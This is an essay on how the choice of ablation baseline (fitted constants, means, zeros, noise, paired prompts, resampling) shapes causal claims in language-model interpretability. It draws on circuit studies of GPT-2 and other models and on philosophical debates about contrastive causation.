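Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to locate the components of a model that recall a fact. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". The experimenter adds random noise to the tokens that name the tower, which makes "Paris" less likely. The experimenter then restores some of the original activations and measures what share of the lost probability returns.

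Li and Janson replaced the noisy tokens with a constant. They fitted it on 60% of the prompts, so that the run with the restored activations came as close as possible to the intact model, and tested it on the rest. On the test prompts, the probability of the right answer averaged 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The table gives the share of the lost probability that was recovered when they restored activations in groups of five neighbouring layers.

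| Activations restored | Noise | Best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token, most effective group | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the last token, groups centred on layers 15 to 23 (average) | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLP blocks at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLP blocks at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

Constants separate the important attention layers from the others more sharply than noise does. They also weaken one of the original findings, that MLP blocks do something uniquely important at the last token of the subject. Restoring that token alone had 57% of the effect of restoring all the subject tokens when noise was used, but 32% when constants were used.

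Fitting a constant to help the restored activations could exaggerate their importance, although the near-zero results for the middle layers show that it does not do so everywhere. Nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores these facts, so the sharper results may not be more accurate.

### Later use

Other researchers have mostly treated optimal ablation as one option among several. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes it as a novel approach alongside zeros and means. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives to zero but use means for their own robustness check. One obstacle is that optimal ablation becomes computationally intractable as models grow, according to the benchmark *MIB* (2025). *MIB* fitted the constants separately from the circuit search, and the resulting circuits scored about the same as those found with means.

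A cheaper approach is to approximate the best constant with a formula. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, does this for networks that engineers want to shrink. For each input s, let *aₛ* be the component's value, *gₛ* the slope of the loss at that value and *hₛ* its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. The approximate best constant is

c = (Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ) / Σ hₛ

provided that the total curvature is positive. If the loss compares the network with its own output, as Li and Janson's does, the slopes are normally zero, because the original value already gives a perfect match. The formula then gives an average of the component's values that puts more weight on inputs where small changes do more harm. If the curvature is the same everywhere, c is the ordinary mean.

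The approximation can fail badly when the readout is not close to linear. With the squared readout and squared-error loss, the curvature is 8 at both 4 and 6, so the formula gives 5, which is the most damaging value between 4 and 6.

### One gap, several constants

Li and Janson say that optimal ablation gives the unique answer to their question. The performance gap is unique, but more than one constant may produce it. Under the squared readout, for example, 4 and 6 both do no damage. Researchers therefore should not treat the fitted constant as the component's neutral state. Li and Janson could reply that their theorem concerns only how much performance the component accounts for, which is the same for all tied constants.

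The reported gap is unique only if the search finds the best constant. For the squared readout, a search that starts from the mean, 5, starts where the slope of the loss is zero, so gradient descent stays there and gives a gap of 1 instead of 0. A small random push would fix this example. In a real network, with hundreds of numbers to adjust, a flat starting point is unlikely, but the search can still stop at a constant that is better than those near it but not the best overall. A reported optimal gap is therefore an upper limit on the true one.

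Ties and interactions matter more when researchers ablate several components. Suppose that two components, *a* and *b*, always equal each other, with a value of either 4 or 6, and the output is (*a* − 5)(*b* − 5), which is always 1. If we replace only one component, the best constant is 5 and the gap is 1. If we replace both with 5, the output is 0 and the gap is still 1. But if we fit the constants jointly, we can set both components to 4, or both to 6, and the gap is 0, so removing both components does less damage than removing either one.

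Asiaee encountered such interactions in a small image classifier. Constants fitted separately worked poorly when applied together, and refitting them jointly helped. But when three quarters of the units in one layer were kept, the refitted network agreed with the original on 72.0% of tests that swapped activations between inputs, compared with 85.8% for a version that used means. The two methods also removed different units, so the constants alone do not explain the difference.

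### What the question leaves to the researcher

The best constant can contain information that all the task prompts share, but not information about which prompt the model is processing. The imaginary head from earlier outputs 6 whenever a name has occurred before and adds half its output to the logit difference. Every indirect-object prompt repeats a name, so a constant of 6 reproduces the head's output exactly and the optimal gap is 0. If half the prompts have no repeated name, the head outputs 0 on those. The best constant under squared error on the logit difference is then 3, which leaves the difference wrong by 1.5 on every prompt.

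Li and Janson can fairly reply that their question is about a particular task, so its answer should change with the task. They also want researchers to study much broader tasks, using samples of ordinary training text, where fewer signals would be constant. But if the answer depends on the task, a gap of zero shows only that the component does not need to vary on that task.

The best constant also depends on the loss. If a component with the copy readout is 4 on 90% of inputs and 6 on the rest, the best constant is 4.2 for squared error but 4 for absolute error. The result can also depend on whether the output is compared with the model's own predictions or with the correct answers. If a component adds noise that changes the predictions without making them worse on average, it matters under the first comparison but not the second.

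Li and Janson give practical reasons for measuring loss against the model's own predictions. This takes fewer examples than comparing with the text, because the model gives a probability for every token while the text supplies only one correct next token. A model may also be less accurate on one task in exchange for better performance elsewhere. Part of the network could then be more accurate on that task than the whole, and a search for the most accurate circuit would leave out components that the model uses. These are good reasons when the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, though Li and Janson used a different loss for factual recall, based on the probability of the model's top answer.

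The remaining requirement is the best performance, which Li and Janson defend by comparing two total ablations of the same component. If one does more harm, lost information cannot explain the difference, because both remove all of the component's information. This argument is strong if the aim is to measure deletion, but irrelevant to an engineer guarding against a fault.

Li and Janson describe importance as a way of summarising many causal effects, and concede that there may be no rigorous way to prove one summary correct. They justify their choice of question by its usefulness in applications.

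### When the constants do some of the work

A circuit test replaces most of the network at once, so fitted constants can affect the result more. Even with one constant per component, GPT-2 small has more than 18,000 numbers to adjust. If these numbers can push the remaining components towards the right output, low loss may partly reflect the fitting rather than the circuit.

Li and Janson raise this objection themselves. They first reply that constants only remove computation, since they add no new way of processing the input. They also use one constant per component instead of one per connection, partly because per-connection constants might increase what the network can compute.

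But a fixed vector can change behaviour greatly by altering how existing components respond. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training only vectors added to a model's activations often came close to full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Li and Janson found a related case when they replaced the outputs of GPT-2 XL's later attention layers at the last token with constants fitted to imitate the full model. On a test of classifying Wikipedia topics, the best of these reduced networks was 18.0 percentage points more accurate than the full model. Cutting off the later attention layers may explain much of that gain, but the reduced network clearly showed an ability that the full model's answers did not.

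Their second reply is an experiment. They compared circuits from their search with random circuits of similar size, fitting constants for both.

| Task and baseline | Loss, random circuits | Loss, searched circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, means | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Indirect object, best constants | 2.723 | 0.176 |
| Greater-than, means | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Greater-than, best constants | 0.900 | 0.029 |

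On the indirect-object task, replacing means with fitted constants lowered the random circuits' loss by 40%, but their loss was still about 15 times that of the searched circuit. Li and Janson stopped the fitting after 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, though a smaller trial suggested that more training would help the random circuits only a little.

This is good evidence that constants cannot produce the behaviour from an arbitrary set of connections. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the search finds a working mechanism the intact model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson accept that this could happen, but think a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because these would waste capacity. But the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit show that some redundancy remains after training.

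Low loss is not enough to distinguish such mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits with little overlap both reproduce a model's performance on a task. The circuit with lower loss is also not always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from repeated runs of the same search method, and found that a circuit with a higher faithfulness score could behave worse on new prompts.

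## The alternatives a questioner has in mind

Replacing a component's activation with Li and Janson's best constant shows how well a model could do without that component. People often ask a narrower question, such as why the model answered "John" rather than "Mary". On one view, such a question already determines the baseline, which is the component's activation on a prompt where the answer is "Mary". The researcher should copy that activation into the original run and see how the answer changes.

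The view fits the way people talk. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review of social-science research that found people explain things to each other with contrastive statements. If each statement specifies one alternative, paired-prompt ablation is privileged relative to most questions people ask.

### Building a pair

A researcher builds a pair by changing the part of a prompt that the question is about and keeping the rest. Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs for *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), such as the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of".

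Copying activations between two prompts cannot reveal components that respond only to what the prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that respond to the fact that the answer is a country.

The researcher also has to choose which way to copy activations. Copying from the Biden prompt into the Merkel run tests whether a component is necessary for "Germany", while copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Germany". Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can differ. If the output needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting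 only one does not break it.

### Two prompts that lead to "Mary"

In the indirect-object circuit, four "S-inhibition" heads steer later heads, called name movers, away from the repeated name. Name movers copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with the outputs the same heads produce on several kinds of altered prompt. The table applies their results to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". A positive logit difference favours "John".

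| Names in the replacement prompt | Its right answer | Logit difference after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary (original) | John | 3.55 |
| Gary and Nora … Gary | Nora | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | −0.99 |
| Nora and Gary … Gary | Nora | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | −3.16 |

Two of these prompts have "Mary" as the right answer. With one, the model switches firmly to "Mary", but with the other it still prefers "John" by 1.77. Activations from "John and Mary … Mary" also make the model favour "Mary", although the right answer to that prompt is "John".

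The explanation is that these heads mainly signal a position. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes it, the dominant signal is to avoid the first or the second name, whichever is repeated. In "John and Mary … Mary", the repeated name comes second. If we copy that signal into the original prompt, the name movers avoid the second name there, which is John. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all six results fairly well:

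logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if the signal matches the original and −1 if it is reversed. Name is 1 if the repeated name is the same, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if the two names have swapped roles.

The question "why John rather than Mary?" specifies the alternative output (e* in Schaffer's four-part form) but leaves at least two candidates for the alternative cause, c*. A researcher who picks one is adding a detail that the question didn't specify.

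Replacing all the names with three different ones, as in "Gary and Nora … Naomi", removes the repetition of a name, which swapping the two names' roles preserves, so it tests something different. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for finding out what each component tracks, and broad ones for confirming a whole circuit.

### The same head under two pairs

Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of pair can determine which attention heads appear to matter. They ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts, restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

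When they changed only the last name, turning "Mary and John … Mary" into "Mary and John … John", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three main name movers. They then kept the last name and replaced the first two, as in "Gary and Nora … Mary", and detected all three main name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

The circuit explains the second result. "John" no longer appears in the altered prompt, so restoring the signal to avoid the first name only steers the name movers towards "Nora". Restoring a name mover's own output adds "John" directly. An S-inhibition head therefore matters when the alternative is a different repeated name, but hardly at all when it is a prompt without John. The two name movers not found with the first pair may still have had some effect, since the threshold depends on the size of the other heads' effects.

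### Why the start year ends in 01

The greater-than task needs a different kind of pair. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For this prompt, their score was the total probability of end years after 32 minus the total probability of the rest. The score averaged 81.7% across start years.

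The replacement input has a start year ending in 01. A component that favours years after the start year will then favour everything from 02 upwards, including 31 wrong answers when the original year is 1732. If the replacement year were 1798 instead, the component would favour only 99, which is still a right answer, and the score might barely fall.

They used activations from the 01 prompts everywhere outside their proposed circuit, and the score remained at 72.7%. When they gave the 01 prompts to the circuit and the normal prompts to everything else, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones.

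This pair can help explain why the model gives later years more probability than earlier ones, but not why it gives 1740 more than 1790, since both are right answers and count equally toward the score. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how long wars and similar events usually last. A researcher could test that by keeping the start year and changing "war" to "dynasty".

### Noise or another word

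Causal tracing, the 2022 method for locating factual recall, corrupted prompts with random noise instead of replacing words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. The pattern reversed for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, where word replacement gave results up to four times as concentrated.

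They suspected that noise pushes the network off-distribution, and results on the indirect-object task gave some support for this. On normal prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the last name, these heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' signals recovered about half of the lost logit difference (0.49) under noise, but all of it (1.04) when another name had replaced the last one.

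Zhang and Nanda also say the two methods found mostly different heads on the greater-than task, though the difference is smaller in their detailed results. By logit difference, each method found five helpful heads, three of which were the same. Three heads also appeared harmful with noise but not with word replacement.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods address different questions. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in the prompt helps explain why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome". Adding noise doesn't specify an alternative answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the word-replacement experiment to compute a logit difference.

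Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that researchers had rarely added noise in recent work, partly because the results depend heavily on the amount. Paired prompts remain common. *APP* (2025), which speeds up circuit discovery, still uses new names for the indirect-object task and years ending in 01 for the greater-than task. The contrast between paired prompts can easily become unclear. In *APP*, the example prompt changes only the third name, but the command that generates the data replaces all three.

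Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used two kinds of pair for multiple-choice questions, one that changes which letter labels the right option and one that changes the option's content. Their other evidence suggests that models first select an option and later match it to a letter, so using only one kind of pair could miss a stage.

### Choosing a reference for input features

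Researchers who divide credit for an output among the input features face the same choice. Many use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds the features one at a time in random order and credits each with the average change it makes to the output. It is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of fairness conditions.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this uniqueness is lost in practice because the rule requires the model's output when some features are absent, and researchers fill in the absent features in different ways. One method averages the model's output over training examples that match the features already added. In a model that predicted the progress of diabetes, this method gave credit to seven of the ten features even though they had no effect on the prediction. After a tiny amount of noise made every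 value unique, all ten features received identical credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi instead take the missing values from one reference input and support this method with a uniqueness result. The result gives the reference only relative privilege, because someone still has to choose it.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates the effect of that choice with a moving company whose model recommends only men who are good at lifting. For such a man, we can calculate how much credit his sex and his lifting ability each get for the recommendation by comparing him with each kind of applicant.

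| Compared with | Share of applicants | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, poor lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Averaging over the actual applicants gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, so the model looks almost fair. Giving all four rows equal weight yields 0.375 for each. But for someone who suspects discrimination, the most informative alternative is the last row alone, which no sample of actual applicants would include. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend starting with the question and choosing references relevant to it.

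Doctors often want to know what makes a scan abnormal. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that an input of all zeros is often meaningless in medicine. Their baseline is a clinically normal version of the patient's own data, produced by a generative model. On three medical datasets, it gave more faithful attributions than standard baselines. A normal scan is still the wrong baseline for a doctor who wants to know why the model diagnosed pneumonia rather than tuberculosis.

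### Which alternatives are admissible

The philosopher Reiss argues in the talk *Contrastive Causation* that, except in the simplest cases, stating contrasts does not help without an account of which ones are admissible. Suppose some plants die while the gardener naps. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the queen had. Yet people say the gardener's napping caused the deaths and the queen's official duties did not. People also do not say that eating a cooked breakfast caused someone to give a talk, although eating poisoned porridge instead would have prevented the talk.

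The poisoned porridge problem also arises in ablation. A destructive enough replacement of almost any component will turn a sensible answer into nonsense. That contrast is true, but we learn nothing about the component from it.

On Reiss's account, context determines which contrasts are admissible. It includes the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people involved, and the presuppositions and norms of whoever analyses the case. It rules out the porridge if nobody had any reason to consider it, but it often leaves several alternatives.

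"Why Rome?" could mean why Rome rather than Paris, Moscow or Cairo. Suppose a component encodes only the continent of a landmark. Copying its activation from a prompt about the Louvre changes nothing, while copying it from a prompt about the Pyramids might change the answer. If it does, the claim that this component caused "Rome" rather than some other city is not well defined under Northcott's condition, because the alternatives don't all lead to the same verdict.

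### What the questioner does not know

A questioner may also overlook the alternative that matters most. Someone who assumes that heads pass on names, and never considers positions, would change the names but keep their order. Wang and colleagues ran this test on the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. Copying outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads themselves, while altering the position signal had at least 88%. A questioner who ran only the first test would have concluded that these earlier heads hardly matter.

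A defender of the view can reply that the baseline should come from the alternatives a well-informed user would consider. Reiss discusses a similar approach in law. The owners of the Empire Jamaica sent the ship to sea without properly licensed officers, and it later collided with another vessel. To judge whether the owners caused the collision, we compare what they did with what the law required, whether or not they knew the law.

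This reply improves the choice of baseline but weakens the claim that the question determines it. No rule specifies the proper contrast for an attention head. Wang and colleagues suspected a position signal only after studying where the heads attended, and then built prompts to test for it. To be well informed, a user would therefore need results from the kind of experiment that the baseline was supposed to guide.

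The two versions of the view can therefore recommend different experiments. Using the alternatives a user actually considers is easy and answers the question as asked, but it can miss the mechanism. An experimenter is more likely to find the mechanism by using the alternatives a well-informed user would consider, but can't identify them from the question alone. The second version still respects the user if it corrects only false beliefs and keeps the user's purpose fixed. For instance, a manager who wants to know whether hiring is fair has a reason to compare the man with a woman who lifts well, even if the manager never thought of that comparison.

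### What the replacement gives away

Li and Janson object that a paired prompt leaves some information in place. Their objection is stronger for some pairs than others. When the two names swap roles, anyone who knows the rule can recover the original from the replacement. The logit difference of −3.16 is close to 3.55 with the sign flipped, so the swap has reversed the information instead of removing it.

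The greater-than pair avoids this problem. Every start year becomes 01, so the replacement contains no information about the original year, although it keeps the century and the noun. Random fresh names similarly contain no information about the original names but keep the rest of the sentence. A pair can thus remove all information about the feature under study while only partially ablating the component. Li and Janson used fresh names when they found that paired prompts rank components much as their fitted constants do.

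Someone who asks what the network loses without the original names should replace them with new ones. But if the question is why the network answered "John" rather than "Mary", a replacement that points to "Mary" is appropriate, because the aim is to see what reverses the answer.

### Behaviour with no obvious partner

Researchers have mostly built pairs for tasks in which one word determines the answer. Even for these tasks, they had to exclude a lot of material. Hanna and colleagues left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token, and Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects.

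Suppose a user asks why a model wrote a cautious essay rather than a bold one. Many prompts would have produced a bold essay, but the two texts would soon differ in length and content, so a researcher could not compare them position by position. The researcher could instead keep the cautious essay up to a point where the model wrote "may" rather than "will", then change "careful" to "confident" in the instructions. That would explain one word, and the user would have to decide whether that word is representative of the whole essay.

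Another option is to compare average activations over many cautious and many bold essays, much as Marshall and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests. This doesn't require matching positions, but the two collections may also differ in subject, length and quality. A language model could instead rewrite each prompt, as the generative model did for medical data, although it might change more than the tone. Zhang and Nanda allow noise when no suitable replacement words exist, but this gives up the specific alternative the user asked about.

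## The case for contrast pluralism

Each of the six baselines suits some questions and misleads on others. Contrast pluralists explain this by denying that a component has a causal role as such, which a better baseline might eventually measure. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An ablation sets a component to a specified alternative.
2. The measured effect depends on that alternative.
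3. Reasonable alternatives lead to different verdicts about the same component or circuit, sometimes with opposite signs.
4. No alternative passes every test of privilege.
5. So a component has causal roles only relative to contrasts.

The first two steps are hard to deny, because an effect is by definition the difference between two runs, one of which contains the alternative. The claim that no baseline is privileged rests on the failures of particular baselines. For example, the effect of setting a component to zero depends on how we parameterize the network, an average can be a value the component never takes, random draws require choosing a set of inputs to draw from, and paired prompts leave in place the information the two prompts share.

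Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that a component's causal role consists in what would happen under interventions, as Woodward's theory suggests. Otherwise, there could be a further quantity that good baselines measure correctly and bad ones don't, just as two thermometers can disagree because one is broken. The second is that a baseline must pass the tests of privilege to be privileged. A defender of resampling could reply that a privileged baseline can still leave the experimenter a choice.

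### How far the scores move

The main evidence that reasonable alternatives disagree comes from Miller and colleagues, who retested three published circuits. One was the 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task, which had scored 87% when averages over three-name prompts replaced the activations outside it. They changed several parts of that test:

- Copying activations from individual three-name prompts, instead of averaging over them, lowered the score.
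- Ablating connections between components, instead of whole outputs, raised it. In one version the median was well over 100%, which means that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered it.

Depending on the combination, the score could fall below 0%, where the circuit favours the wrong name, or rise above 100%. The original score divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit scores 30,000%.

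Only part of this movement supports contrast pluralism. Ablating connections instead of outputs changes which parts of the network the experimenter replaces, not what replaces them, and that choice alone can have a very large effect. In the copying circuits Makou and colleagues studied, keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The switch from averages to individual prompts does change the baseline. On the indirect-object circuit, its effect was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated whole outputs, but not when they ablated connections.

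The baseline had a much larger effect on a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The model, Pythia-2.8B, completes prompts such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with "football". The score is how often it ranks the correct sport highest among football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues changed the baseline from average activations to activations from a prompt about another athlete, the circuit's score dropped to 0%.

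Miller and colleagues explain that the other athlete always played a different sport. The model scored about 33%, the same as guessing, when averages replaced every activation, and 0% when the activations came from the other athlete's prompt. A model that is always wrong still provides information, since anyone who knew this could use its answer to rule out one of the three sports. Miller and colleagues call the method resampling, but requiring different sports makes it a paired-prompt ablation, since a random draw would sometimes have come from an athlete in the same sport.

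The circuit therefore faces a different task under each baseline. With averages, it has to identify the sport with little or no information from the rest of the network, whereas with the paired prompts it has to outweigh activity elsewhere in the network that favours another sport. A circuit can do the first without being able to do the second. Miller and colleagues also say that the 0% does not refute the original hypothesis, because the original aim was to locate factual recall, not to find every component involved.

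Newer models show the opposite pattern. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on a more concentrated circuit, and tests the circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. For completing Python documentation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 when averages replaced those activations, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The differences between baselines seem to grow as an experimenter ablates more connections. This fits Oskin's results, in which three baselines gave roughly the same results for removing a circuit but different results for removing everything else.

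There is less evidence that changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. The clearest case is the attention head in Gemma-2-2B, where zero ablation weakened a feature but mean ablation slightly strengthened it, in a single run.

### Cases where the baselines agree

Different baselines often give roughly similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zero-ablating five heads reduced arithmetic performance by 60.2%, and mean-ablating them reduced it by 55.4%. *Beyond Importance* reports that the choice between zero and mean ablation affected the size of its main measure but not its sign.

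*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found the same result with three baselines. It studied models that see sums with answers one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and continue the pattern. After the researchers ablated the heads responsible, the models always gave the ordinary sum, whether the replacements were zeros, averages, or values chosen separately for each prompt.

A pluralist can explain this agreement. The averages came from 100 ordinary sums, so they lacked any signal to add one, just as zeros did. Averages over off-by-one prompts might have preserved that signal and left the behaviour intact. If so, the three methods agreed because they all tested the same contrast, between the signal's presence and its absence.

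### Whether the question or the ablation comes first

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine the best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is the compiled network that calculates proportions. One of its connections carries only position information, so it looks unnecessary when its value is swapped but essential when its value is set to zero.

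Conmy and colleagues had searched this network by swapping activations, but graded the results against the connections that are necessary when activations are set to zero. Miller and colleagues graded against the connections that are necessary when activations are swapped, and had every search method ablate connections. All three methods then recovered the circuits of both compiled networks perfectly. The earlier low scores came from searching with one contrast and grading with another.

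In an online discussion of the study, a commenter argued that every clear enough question has a correct ablation. For instance, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros. A co-author agreed, saying this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task".

The two statements differ, however, on whether an experimenter can choose the wrong ablation. On the commenter's view, the question comes first, so an ablation can be wrong for it. If the ablation determines the task, every ablation is right for the task it defines. That account must be incomplete, because an engineer who plans to delete a head but tests it by resampling has chosen the wrong ablation, since the test may not predict what deletion will do.

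The commenter's example also shows how clear a question has to be, because "from scratch" does not specify whether constants are allowed. Someone rebuilding a behaviour could include a few, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did when they used averages to prune GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues had also recommended zeros for finding the mechanism that makes the model produce a name, and averages for finding the one that determines which name. A commenter pointed out that averages over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros for the first purpose, and an author conceded that the wording was imprecise.

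### Three theses about the choice

People who say that a result depends on the baseline may mean any of three things:

- **Unstated contrast.** A claim such as "this head matters" is incomplete until someone states the alternative.
- **One right baseline per question.** A clear enough question determines which baseline to use.
- **Mere convention.** The choice resembles driving on the left or the right, where either rule works if everyone follows it.

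The changing scores support the thesis that claims have an unstated contrast, but they don't show that the choice of contrast is mere convention. Similarly, "the town is 40 kilometres away" is incomplete because the distance depends on where we measure from, but an ambulance driver going there needs the distance from the ambulance.

One way to test whether a choice is a convention is to ask whether everyone could switch without harm, as a country can when it changes the side of the road it drives on. Switching from zeros to resampling would do harm if engineers use the test to decide which activations to delete. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are nearly constant, so resampling them should do little harm. The engineers would conclude that they could safely delete them, but the model would collapse when they did.

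The smaller role left for convention is in choosing among baselines that suit a question equally well. If a researcher only wants to know whether a head distinguishes the Colosseum from landmarks in other countries, the Louvre and the Kremlin may both work, and laboratories could agree on one to make their results comparable.

We also can't conclude from the changing scores that every question has one right baseline. A question can be too vague to determine one, or answering it can require something that no available replacement provides. Miller and colleagues themselves say that there is often no clearly correct method.

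### Faulty baselines

Baselines would also disagree if some of them were faulty. Oskin found that using zeros as the baseline made circuits look self-sufficient for a reason unrelated to the circuits. In the sports example, much of the damage could be spoofing, which Li and Janson regard as a defect in a measure of importance.

Some of the disagreement may be approximation error, according to a suggestion in the online discussion. On this view, a researcher would ideally run the network with every possible replacement and average the outputs. Using the average activation or a single random draw takes less compute, but only estimates that result. The estimate can be wrong. For the squared readout, the average output is 1, but the average activation produces 0. If a researcher wants the average output, the average activation is just a bad estimate of it, and its disagreement with resampling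 is not evidence for pluralism.

Pluralists can accept all of this, because they don't have to treat every baseline as equally good. They only need some disagreements to remain after we discard the faulty baselines. The best examples are less dramatic than a score of 0%. Zhang and Nanda used two kinds of altered prompt on the indirect-object task, and each revealed different heads. Both kinds were ordinary sentences, and neither experiment seems to have malfunctioned. The experiments compared the original prompt with different alternatives.

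Calling a baseline faulty also usually presupposes a purpose. Zero, for instance, is still the right baseline for someone who plans to delete part of the network. Some baselines, such as an arbitrary enormous number, may be faulty for every purpose anyone has. Pluralism allows for this, because a baseline can produce a true causal claim that nobody has a reason to make.

### Causation without a hidden contrast

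Invariantists reject the step from contrasts to relative causal roles. On their view, whether one event causes another does not depend on which alternatives people have in mind. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, respond to Schaffer with roughly this definition:

c causes e if both occur, and some relevant alteration of c would have led to something significantly different from e

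Contrasts still appear in the definition, but the speaker doesn't choose them. Eliminating c completely always counts as a relevant alteration, as does anything between c and its elimination. Further alterations come from norms, such as those about what usually happens, how things are supposed to function, and what people have reason to do. These norms explain why the napping gardener, but not the queen, caused the plants to die.

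According to Montminy and Russo, context affects only which causal claims are worth making. Forest rangers investigating a fire would not mention oxygen, while visitors from a planet without it might mention only oxygen. The rangers would consider the claim "oxygen was a cause of the fire" pointless but not false.

Their best counterexample to Schaffer is a poisoning. An assassin puts 5 milligrams of poison in someone's coffee after considering 10, and either dose would have been fatal. Suppose people discussing the death consider only the larger dose as the alternative and wish the victim had survived. On Schaffer's account, they could truly say that putting in 5 milligrams was not a cause of the death, but nobody would say that.

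Ablation produces similar cases. If we replace a component's activation on a prompt about one footballer with its activation on a prompt about another, the model may still answer "football". This would not show that the component plays no part in recalling the sport.

This is a good objection to the theory that an unqualified causal sentence takes its contrast from the conversation, but it is weaker against contrast pluralism about components. Montminy and Russo accept the full claim that 5 milligrams rather than 10 did not cause death rather than survival. So when researchers state their contrasts, pluralists and invariantists can agree about the result of every ablation. They disagree about whether "this component matters" can be true or false without a contrast.

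### When almost everything matters

An invariantist could say that a component matters if some baseline shows that it does. But unless the baselines are restricted, almost every component would matter, because a large enough replacement value breaks almost any network.

Montminy and Russo avoid this by counting only relevant alterations, but their definition is hard to apply to an activation because it is unclear what eliminating one means. Suppose it means setting the value to zero. When the component with the squared readout is at 6, zeroing it raises the output from 1 to 25, so the component is a cause of the output. Now suppose we rewrite the network so that the component subtracts 6 and the readout adds it back. On the same input, the component's value is now 0, so zeroing it changes nothing. The only other ordinary value, which was 4 and is now −2, also gives an output of 1. The network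 computes the same function, but the component is no longer a cause by this definition.

The invariantist could drop zero and rely on statistical norms, so that the relevant alterations are the values the component takes on ordinary inputs. The rewriting doesn't change which alternatives count, and they are the same ones that resampling draws from. But this test only determines whether a component can change the answer, so a component that changes it on one input in a million passes, as does one that changes it on half of them. Researchers usually want to rank components, which requires deciding how much weight each alternative gets, so the result again depends on the distribution of inputs.

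### McDonald's argument for relativism

*Causal Models and Causal Relativism* (McDonald, 2025) gives a more general reply to invariantism. Many philosophers analyse causation with causal models, which consist of variables, the values each can take, and equations that describe how some variables depend on others. In a simple version, one event causes another if changing the first would change the second in at least one suitable model. Since one suitable model is enough, whether one event causes another does not seem to be relative to anything.

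McDonald argues that a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities. In one example, a pigeon called Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She pecks at a scarlet chip. Whether she pecked because the chip was red depends on which colours it could have been. If it could only have been scarlet or cyan, any red chip would have been scarlet, so its being red made the difference. If it could have been any colour, it could have been crimson, a red that Alice would have ignored.

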